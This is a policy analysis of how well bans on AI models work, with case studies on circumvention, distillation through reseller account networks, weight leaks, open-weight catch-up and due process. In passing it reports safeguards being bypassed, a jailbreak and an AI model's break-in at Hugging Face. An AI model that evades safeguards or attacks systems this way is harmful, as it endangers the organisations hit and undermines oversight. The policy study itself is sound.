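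These results replaced a more dramatic finding. An earlier version by the same two economists, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), looked at about 8,000 users and reported that output fell by around 50% for two working days. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of making a release on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity. The estimated disruption therefore depends heavily on whom researchers count and what they measure.

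The evidence that people looked for a way around the ban is more consistent. Italian searches about VPNs rose 52 points above the expected level on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that more Italians used Tor, a network that hides where its users are, through its unlisted entry points. Their number rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level after the ban ended, which suggests that people had wanted VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

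A search shows interest but doesn't show whether the person gained access, and neither study could count the people who did. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers. Programmers had legal alternatives too, including GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, and the recently launched chatbots Claude and Bard, so some of the people who kept working normally may have switched to one of those.

This leakage mattered little to the Italian authority, which wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data. Losing a national market gave the company a reason to respond even if some Italians still had access. A ban meant to stop attacks can allow much less leakage, because the attackers may be the people most determined to use the model.

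### Where India's TikTok users went

India has banned TikTok since June 2020, long enough to show what users switch to in the long term. Local companies seemed to benefit at first. One rival video app said it had gained 22 million users in 48 hours, according to Reuters' *Indian video-sharing apps surge in popularity on TikTok ban* (2020).

Most of those users did not stay with Indian apps. In the first year, Indians posted about six million videos a day on Instagram Reels, compared with 2.5 million on the Indian app Moj, according to local media figures in The Star's *India’s influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). Most of the Indian substitutes eventually closed, Time reports, and India became the biggest market for both Instagram and YouTube.

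An economist whom Meta hired for an antitrust trial measured how much Indians shifted to Meta's apps after India banned TikTok. He compared India with a combination of other countries whose usage had matched India's before the ban. Two weeks after the ban began, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook. After nine months the increase was over 60%, while Facebook use in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group. Meta wanted to prove that it competed with TikTok, but that motive is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

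The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore found that, after the move, creators from villages and small towns could not regain their TikTok audiences. *Regulating Social Media* (2025) reports on a survey in Nepal, which also banned the app. Many respondents said that Instagram and Facebook filled the same role, but some missed TikTok's editing tools and said older people had found it easier to use.

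India's ban was fairly successful if its purpose was to reduce the use of Chinese apps, but it would have failed as a ban on short videos because people watched them elsewhere. During the uncertainty over the American ban, some users moved from TikTok, which had worried Congress, to RedNote, another Chinese-owned app.

AI users can switch more easily than these social media users could. People stay on a social app partly because their friends are there, but a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a line of code. If officials ban a model for an ability that its rivals share, they should expect most of its users to have that ability again within days. If the rivals are clearly weaker, switching is harmless and makes the ban less disruptive for the public.

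### Resellers, false accounts and distillation

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its records therefore show how a ban on certain customers works when the developer wants to enforce it. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies gained access anyway and used Claude's answers to train their own models.

| Period or date of Anthropic's count | Companies accused | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
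|---|---|---|---|
| Published February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | More than 16 million |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | More than 151 million |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports the second set, which Anthropic gave to two senators in a letter two days before the Fable 5 order. The third set comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

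The companies sent most of this traffic through resellers, which bought access using large numbers of false accounts and sold it on. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Such accounts are hard to find partly because each one may make no more exchanges than an ordinary user would. In the spring campaign, 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. At the summer peak, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A limit on daily use might catch the summer accounts, but to find the spring ones, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

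It also has to notice such campaigns quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fable 5 was public for three days before the order took it offline. At Alibaba's peak rate, one company could have collected almost 9 million answers in that time.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the Chinese company Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. The June order could at most have interrupted this extraction, because Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

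Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was a distillation case. The attackers, fraudsters and propagandists in the other cases used weaker Claude models. This is mild evidence that criminals did not rush to use Fable 5, though the report covers only misuse Anthropic noticed.

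Outsiders can't easily check these accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified the first three with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo 11 days earlier, and the three government agencies later named six Chinese developers, including all four in the table.

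The published counts don't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the counts do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on the practice. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a student model learned.

The agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and resellers share warning signs, because a network that spreads its traffic across several providers may look harmless to each of them. They also suggest subtly changing the answers suspected distillers receive so that the answers are less useful for training. The serious risk is that a hospital or software company suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Closing the account and allowing an appeal is safer because the customer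 at least knows something is wrong.

A government that wants to prevent distillation has to act before the public release. An order issued three days later may still protect people from other kinds of misuse, but by then a well-organised distiller can already have collected the outputs it needs.

### What chip controls slow and what they miss

Anthropic argues that export controls on advanced chips also limit distillation, because a company needs a lot of computing power to collect a model's answers and train on them at a large scale. The argument is weaker for small training programmes, because fine-tuning a model on a few thousand answers takes so little computing power that chip controls would hardly affect it.

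Smuggling also weakens the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Officials who can't narrow that range can't tell how well their controls are working.

Even so, a chip is much easier to control than an answer from a model. Somebody has to manufacture it, ship it and install it in a building with a large supply of electricity, and smuggling adds cost and delay at each step. An answer from Claude crosses a border in less than a second, and nothing goes missing from anyone's stock. Smuggling is also a poor option for a company that wants tens of thousands of matching chips in one place, with repairs and support from the manufacturer.

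The delay may still be short. Suppose controls leave a Chinese developer with half the computing power it would otherwise have. Anson Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate it halves in about three and a half months, which is how late the developer would reach the ability. At the low end of his range, the requirement halves each year, so the delay would be a year. Either delay could be long enough to repair software, but neither would keep the ability out of reach permanently.

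Chip controls also don't cover companies that rent computing power abroad, which is why the Commerce Department wrote its November rule on foreign data centres. They don't stop people from using a finished model through an American company's servers, either. They can delay a foreign substitute for a banned hosted model, but officials still need another way to control access to the model itself.

### Checking who the user is

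The June order restricted only foreign persons, so an identity check might have let most Americans keep their access, but building one would have been harder than it sounds.

A customer's location does not reveal their nationality, since a French student may be in Boston and an American engineer in Paris. A passport alone doesn't show whether a customer is allowed access either, because US export law treats lawful permanent residents like citizens. A British nurse with a green card could have used Fable 5 under the order, but a provider that checked only her passport would have refused her.

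When a company connects a model to its internal software, the developer may see a single corporate account for 5,000 employees. Greenberg Traurig warns that a licence rule can apply to foreign staff and contractors who reach a model indirectly, even through automated tools. The developer would have to rely on the employer to check these users, and the employer might not know which of its programs use the model.

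Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when it covers a large population. Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 work for a banned group, and a check catches 90% of those 10,000 but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else.

| | Number of people | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the banned group | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990,000 | 999,900 | 98,990,100 |

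The check would stop 9,000 of the group's 10,000 members but also reject about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those rejected would belong to the group. The 1,000 members it missed could share what they obtained with the others. At $1 per check, the first round would cost $100 million, excluding appeals.

Checking users' nationality would also reduce their privacy. To prove that it had obeyed the ban, the developer would need to keep records linking people's identity documents to accounts in which they may have discussed their health, work or politics. A thief who stole those records could do lasting harm. Some people allowed to use the model would stop using it rather than hand over a passport. An Italian regulator banned ChatGPT because it thought OpenAI was collecting too much personal data, so a company that checks nationality to obey one government could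 get into trouble with another.

An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The resellers in Anthropic's reports already ran thousands of false accounts. Requiring a real passport for each account would raise resellers' costs and could shut down the careless ones, but it would also create a market for accounts that real people opened honestly and then sold.

A more proportionate system would require more information from customers as the risk rises. Someone who asks a few questions a day would give little more than they do now. A customer that wants thousands of answers an hour, or access without the usual safeguards, would have to identify its organisation and the people in charge. Resellers should face the strictest checks, including a duty to know their own customers, because one dishonest reseller can let in thousands of users. Anthropic has tightened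 verification for the education, security research and start-up accounts that it says distillers exploit most often.

This system would suit a ban aimed at a particular organisation, such as the China-linked group that officials suspected of using Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 200 partner firms and could have checked each one by hand. The system would be much less useful against a jailbreak of a public model, because an anonymous user might need the jailbreak only once.

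## When the weights are already out

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer can't see who is using the model, repair its safeguards or switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this loss of control as permanent.

A ban can still forbid people to publish the weights, sell access to them or use them at work. But these rules affect only people officials can find, so someone with a copy at home can keep using the model.

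Weights get out when somebody leaks or steals them, or when the developer publishes them. After a leak or theft, the developer can ask websites to take down the unauthorised copies. A developer that published its weights under an open licence has usually given everyone permission to copy them, so the government has to order websites to remove the copies.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of four language models. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and those it approved received the weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that applicants came from research institutions, government agencies and other organisations, and had to accept a licence that barred commercial use.

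About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub.

The files were small enough to spread easily. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the full set took up about 236 gigabytes and the smallest model 14 gigabytes, less than many video games. People soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests, which could remove those copies but not the ones people were passing to each other directly.

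Programmers started building on LLaMA almost at once. Within about a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs the models on an ordinary laptop. It can store each weight in about four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the smallest model to roughly 4 gigabytes. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest model fine-tuned for less than $600 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Another university group made a chatbot called Vicuna and at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could add the differences to get the full model, so a ban that covered only complete models would have missed Vicuna.

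Some of this work could have happened without the leak, since academics could have applied to Meta for the weights. But the leak let hobbyists and start-ups build on the same weights without anyone's approval.

Meta said it would not end its open research, according to Fortune (2023). It had tried to remove the leaked files, but in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it released a stronger model, Llama 2, for free under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. A government trying to contain a dangerous ability could not solve its problem by releasing a stronger model.

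### Mistral's leak and DeepSeek's open release

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but can't bring the file back. Mensch suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, and did not demand the file's removal.

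Mistral's leak came from someone trusted with a copy, and LLaMA's probably did too. Better defences against outside hackers would not prevent leaks of this kind. A spy agency that stole a frontier model, unlike these leakers, would have good reason to keep it to itself. There might then be no public copy for a website to remove, and the developer might never learn of the theft. Bengio and colleagues' finding that no theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025 is therefore only mildly reassuring.

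DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. When DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores later that month, the weights stayed online, and Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 through their own cloud services. That was a reasonable outcome if the worry was privacy because, as AISI notes, people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer. If Italy had objected to what R1 could do, removing the app would have achieved very little.

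### Earlier bans on files

Governments tried to control dangerous files long before AI models. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US law treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP. MIT Press had also published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition to rebuild the program.

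The same rules worked much better against companies. For several years, Netscape sold a version of its browser with weaker encryption abroad, because breaking the law would have put its business at risk. So the controls made ordinary customers' software less secure, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 that requiring a licence to publish source code violated free speech. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before that happened, so the case set no lasting precedent. The panel's reasoning may not help a developer of AI models much either. It relied on the fact that programmers exchange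 ideas by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights.

At the end of 2012, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted designs online for making guns and gun parts with a 3D printer. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019) describes the long legal fight that followed. The State Department told the group to remove the files, on the grounds that putting them on the internet exported them to foreigners. The group asked for an official ruling on each file and sued in 2015 when the rulings didn't come. A court denied its request for a temporary order against the department, and the group lost its appeal in 2016.

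In April 2018 the department was still telling the court that the files threatened national security, but later that month it reached a tentative settlement that would let the group publish them. On 27 July it approved the files for unlimited distribution in a letter. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. They won an urgent order suspending the approval, partly because Defense Distributed had said it would post the files on 1 August.

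The group later told the court that it had published the files as soon as it received the letter, which would mean they had been online for days before the judge acted. The judge said this made no difference to the legal analysis. In November 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington struck down the approval because the department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice the law required and had not explained why files it had recently called dangerous were now safe.

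The states won their case, but the ruling could not retrieve the files already released. A brief gap in a model ban's restrictions can likewise undo years of enforcement. If Commerce licensed a developer to publish its weights and then reversed its decision, even an order issued the next morning could be too late.

The US Commerce Department's export regulations now cover gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer even after someone has posted them online, although published material is usually exempt. A similar clause for dangerous model weights would give officials a legal basis for acting against new uploads, but existing copies would remain.

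### Hosts, cloud companies and hardware

Officials can still address an order to the businesses that make a released model easy to use.

| Who receives the order | What it can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| File hosts | Easy downloads | Torrents, foreign websites and existing copies |
| Cloud companies | Sales of the model as a ready-made service | Private copies on rented servers |
| Businesses | Use at work and in products | Use by individuals and criminals |
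| Chip sellers | New large installations | Chips that people already own or can rent |

A host can recognise an exact copy by its "hash", a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one weight produces a different hash, so the host also needs a way to recognise altered copies. Removal is most useful in the first hours, before many people have downloaded the model, but officials will only know to act then if they have tested the model beforehand.

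The developer's location also matters. The strongest open-weight models in the official tests of 2026 came from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. A US order can bind American hosts but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing on a Chinese website. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the US government could easily end up banning open models built in the United States or running on American servers. A ban on running a model on American servers would take it away from law-abiding American companies and leave foreign attackers with their copies.

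Some of those companies use open models for defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how good the defender's security team is.

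Cloud companies can stop selling a banned model as a service, but they will find it harder to notice a customer who rents a bare server and loads a private copy. Price won't stop that customer, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Equivalent runs with two older Claude models cost about $85.

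Large-scale use is easier to spot. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An attacker who wanted to run hundreds of copies at once would need thousands of chips, and a cloud company could reasonably ask a customer renting that many what they were for.

This limit weakens as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Controls on large installations can therefore delay widespread private use, but probably not for long.

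### Keeping the weights in

A government that wants to contain a model has to protect its weights before anybody copies them, because so little works afterwards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security.

| RAND level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
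| 3 | Criminal gangs and the developer's own insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states |

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for disloyal employees. It expected reaching security level 5 to take years of work and help from national security agencies.

One measure is to limit how fast a server can send out data, which slows theft because the weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly six days to remove 500 gigabytes, and security staff would have time to notice. The server could still answer customers, since text takes up very little space. The limit doesn't help if an employee walks out with a disk, so RAND's levels combine many measures.

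A ban should require the level of security that fits its purpose. If officials want to keep a model from criminal gangs, level 3 may be enough. If they worry about Chinese intelligence, as the June 2026 letter's legal grounds implied, they need level 4 or 5. Shutting down the public service does not provide any of these levels of security. Fable 5's weights still existed during the 18 days it was offline, and the order did nothing to make them harder to steal.

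Giving partners hosted access instead of copies of the weights would have prevented both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5 was safer in this respect than Meta's for LLaMA, because a partner could misuse the model but had no weights to pass on.

For a planned open-weight release, testing before publication takes the place of security. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks to finish safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The model's safeguards were still weak after the delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would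 help develop attacks.

Two weeks might be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but not to make it safe to publish. A government would need the power to extend the delay. The United States doesn't have that power over Z.ai, but it could do more at home. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to build tests for open models now, on the assumption that the models' safeguards will fail, so that officials have an alternative to banning them outright. But The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not so far cover open models, so the government's main process for reviewing models before release leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse.

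### Calculating a ban's useful life

A ban on a hosted model loses most of its value once anyone can download a model that is just as dangerous. Its useful life is the time an open-weight model takes to match the banned ability, minus the time the ban took to start:

useful life = *G* − *D*

Here *G* is the gap between the first closed model with the ability and the first open model that matches it. *D* is the delay between that first closed model and the ban.

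The delay before the June order, *D*, was 66 days, counting from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The cyber ability that worried officials first appeared in that model, and other developers had been trying to catch up since the announcement. Counting from the release of Fable 5 on 9 June would give only three days.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) gives the latest estimate of *G* for cyber ability. It finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall ability.

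| Gap | Basis | Expected match with Mythos Preview | Useful life from 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI's lower figure | 7 August | 56 days |
| 6 months | Barry's lower figure | 7 October | 117 days |
| 7 months | Barry's and AISI's upper figure | 7 November | 148 days |
| 8 months | CAISI's figure for overall ability | 7 December | 178 days |

Officials could have done this calculation before they signed the letter. On 4 June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

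The 18-day order was shorter than every estimate in the table, so open models did not make it pointless. On these estimates, a permanent ban on the same grounds would have been useful for two to six months. A law that took longer to take effect might not have been useful at all. If Congress had published a capability threshold on 7 April and applied it after the 180 days' notice in the FRONTIER Act, it would have taken effect on 4 October. That would have been 58 days too late with a four-month gap, while with a six-month gap the threshold would have been useful for three days.

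These are upper limits, because another closed model may match the banned one first. GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack, and it stayed available throughout the order, though with its own safeguards. A drafter should calculate *G* twice, once for open models and once for any rival already available to the public, and use the shorter result.

The calculation is even less encouraging for a ban on an open-weight model. CAISI dates the open release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in government cyber tests, by 27 July. Even if every host in the world had removed GLM-5.2 on the day of its release and nobody had kept a copy, the ban would have been useful for only about six weeks unless it also covered Kimi K3.

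### Why equal scores may not mean equal danger

All these estimates depend on what the tests measure. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, journalists reported that it was about as good as Mythos at finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* explains that the comparison centred on one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a user open somebody else's records. CAISI tested a wider range of skills and rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. A government that relied on the news reports might have lifted its ban on Mythos months too early.

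GLM-5.3 has a similarly uneven record. According to eWeek, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, a ban on Mythos 5 had therefore lost most of its value for stopping people from finding flaws, but it still had some for stopping them from building attacks.

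Even the score on one test can mislead. ExploitBench gives credit for each step towards a working attack on Chrome's V8 engine, which runs programs from websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the last step, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average. If officials care about complete attacks, they can learn very little from the 32% about how close Kimi K3 is to achieving one.

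Averages can also obscure occasional successes. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who made 20 attempts might expect about two successes, at least against a network as weakly defended as the simulated one, which had no security team watching it.

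Experts disagree about whether open models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and cited GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September at the latest, so the estimate would match it to models from February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The difference is small, and may arise because Anthropic focuses on whether models can build complete attacks, while Epoch AI combines scores from several tests.

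An open model can also do as much damage as a stronger closed one, because the closed model's safeguards limit the help it gives. Fable 5's filters cut its performance on cybersecurity tasks to about the level of Opus 4.8. An open model as good as Opus 4.8 would therefore give most people about as much help with an attack as Fable 5 did, even if it was far behind Mythos 5. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its tools for them.

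Some dangerous tasks don't require a frontier model. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. For this task, the attacker has to be faster than the update, and GLM-5.3's six-month lag behind the best closed model made little difference.

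Evidence of how much harm an open model of this kind causes is still limited. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been openly released in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he saw little public sign that much had changed in the month since its weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

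October's events don't settle the argument. More reports of flaws could mean that attackers are finding them, but defenders with the same models also find and report flaws, and either side may have used closed models. To learn what the release of GLM-5.3 changed, investigators would have to establish which model attackers used in each attack, but a developer has no record of how its model is used on an attacker's own machine.

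## Making the ban fair and able to end

Officials often have to decide on a ban before anyone can measure how much harm a model is doing, so some bans will be mistakes. A government may also use the power to ban models to punish a company it dislikes. Fair procedures help outsiders tell a justified ban from an abusive one, and give the developer a way to get a wrongful ban lifted.

### What officials owe a developer

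On the night of the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts" (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials should base a ban on a published legal power, state their reasons and support them with test results. They should treat equally dangerous models alike and let the developer fix the fault if it can. A court should be able to review the ban, which should end on a set date unless officials justify it again.

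The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before taking away someone's liberty or property, but it may act first in a real emergency. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

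The right procedure depends on the kind of release. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, officials should be able to impose a hold first and hear the developer afterwards, because a two-week hold usually does the developer little harm and nobody can undo the release. If hundreds of millions of people already use a hosted model, a mistaken shutdown does harm within the hour, so officials need stronger evidence and should hold a hearing within days.

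| Requirement | If officials have only hours | If the evidence is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Public legal power | No exception | No exception |
| Stated reasons | A short statement now and a full one within days | A public summary, with the full version for lawyers who have security clearance |
| Tested evidence | One demonstration that officials have repeated themselves | The developer sees the results but not every test task |
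| Equal treatment | Tests of close rivals within days | A judge sees how the rivals scored |
| Chance to fix the fault | After the suspension starts | Enough detail for the developer to find the fault |
| Court review | After the order takes effect | The judge reads the evidence in private |
| End date | An earlier one | No exception |

If the government keeps its evidence of a flaw from the developer, the engineers usually won't know what to fix. Secrecy is easier to justify when the evidence concerns a suspected spy among the developer's customers, since the details might reveal how the government found out, but the developer still needs to know which account to close.

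### Twelve questions from Congress

Six days after the June order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions about it. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to discuss secret material at a classified meeting. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, covers most of the requirements above, so it is a good test of the order.

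| Question | What the members asked | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which laws did Commerce rely on? | The letter cited two legal grounds |
| 2 | Did it follow the process for identifying an emerging technology? | It held no interagency review |
| 3 | What facts showed a military-intelligence risk? | The letter gave none |
| 4 | What tests supported the order, and who ran them? | An official pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body |
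| 5 | Did other models have the same ability, and did they face the same standard? | An official told Axios that no rival surpassed Mythos, but gave no test results |
| 6 | When did officials first raise their concerns? | The White House and Anthropic give different accounts |
| 7 | Did Anthropic get a chance to act voluntarily? | Officials describe hours of talks, and a source at Anthropic describes a 90-minute deadline |
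| 8 and 9 | What would end the restriction and restore public access? | Commerce named Anthropic's commitments only when it lifted the controls |
| 10 | What would earn Anthropic a licence? | The letter explained how to apply, under a regulation that presumes refusal |
| 11 | Who decides whether access returns? | Lutnick signed the letters, but it is unclear who else had to agree |
| 12 | Will other developers get such letters, or will Commerce write a general rule? | An official said he expected more rules |

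Most of the official answers come from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control office, BIS. At a House budget hearing in July, he said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but according to Kessler they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

Of the order's two legal grounds, Kessler's answer better fits the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS act by letter. The emerging-technology law requires those three departments to help identify the technology first, so the answer supports the members' suspicion that Commerce had skipped a step.

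Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but he told her that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

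If CAISI did assess Fable 5 before the order, a short summary of its results could have answered questions 4 and 5. The summary would also have had to explain why CAISI's researchers, by Anthropic's account, later praised even the old safeguards. That praise is hard to reconcile with an emergency so urgent that there was no time to write down the reasons.

The government did better at giving Anthropic a chance to fix the fault, since officials talked to the company both before and after they sent the letter. But Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes a paragraph of the withdrawal letter in which Commerce reserves the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so either, and it promises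 no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Whether the order was retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the order arrived. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to drop both. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

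Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, it had to show that its speech had motivated the government, and the government could then try to show that it would have acted the same way regardless. The judge ruled for Anthropic in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives several reasons for disbelieving the security explanation:

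- The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of the three actions.
- Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
- Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
- The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company after declaring it a danger.

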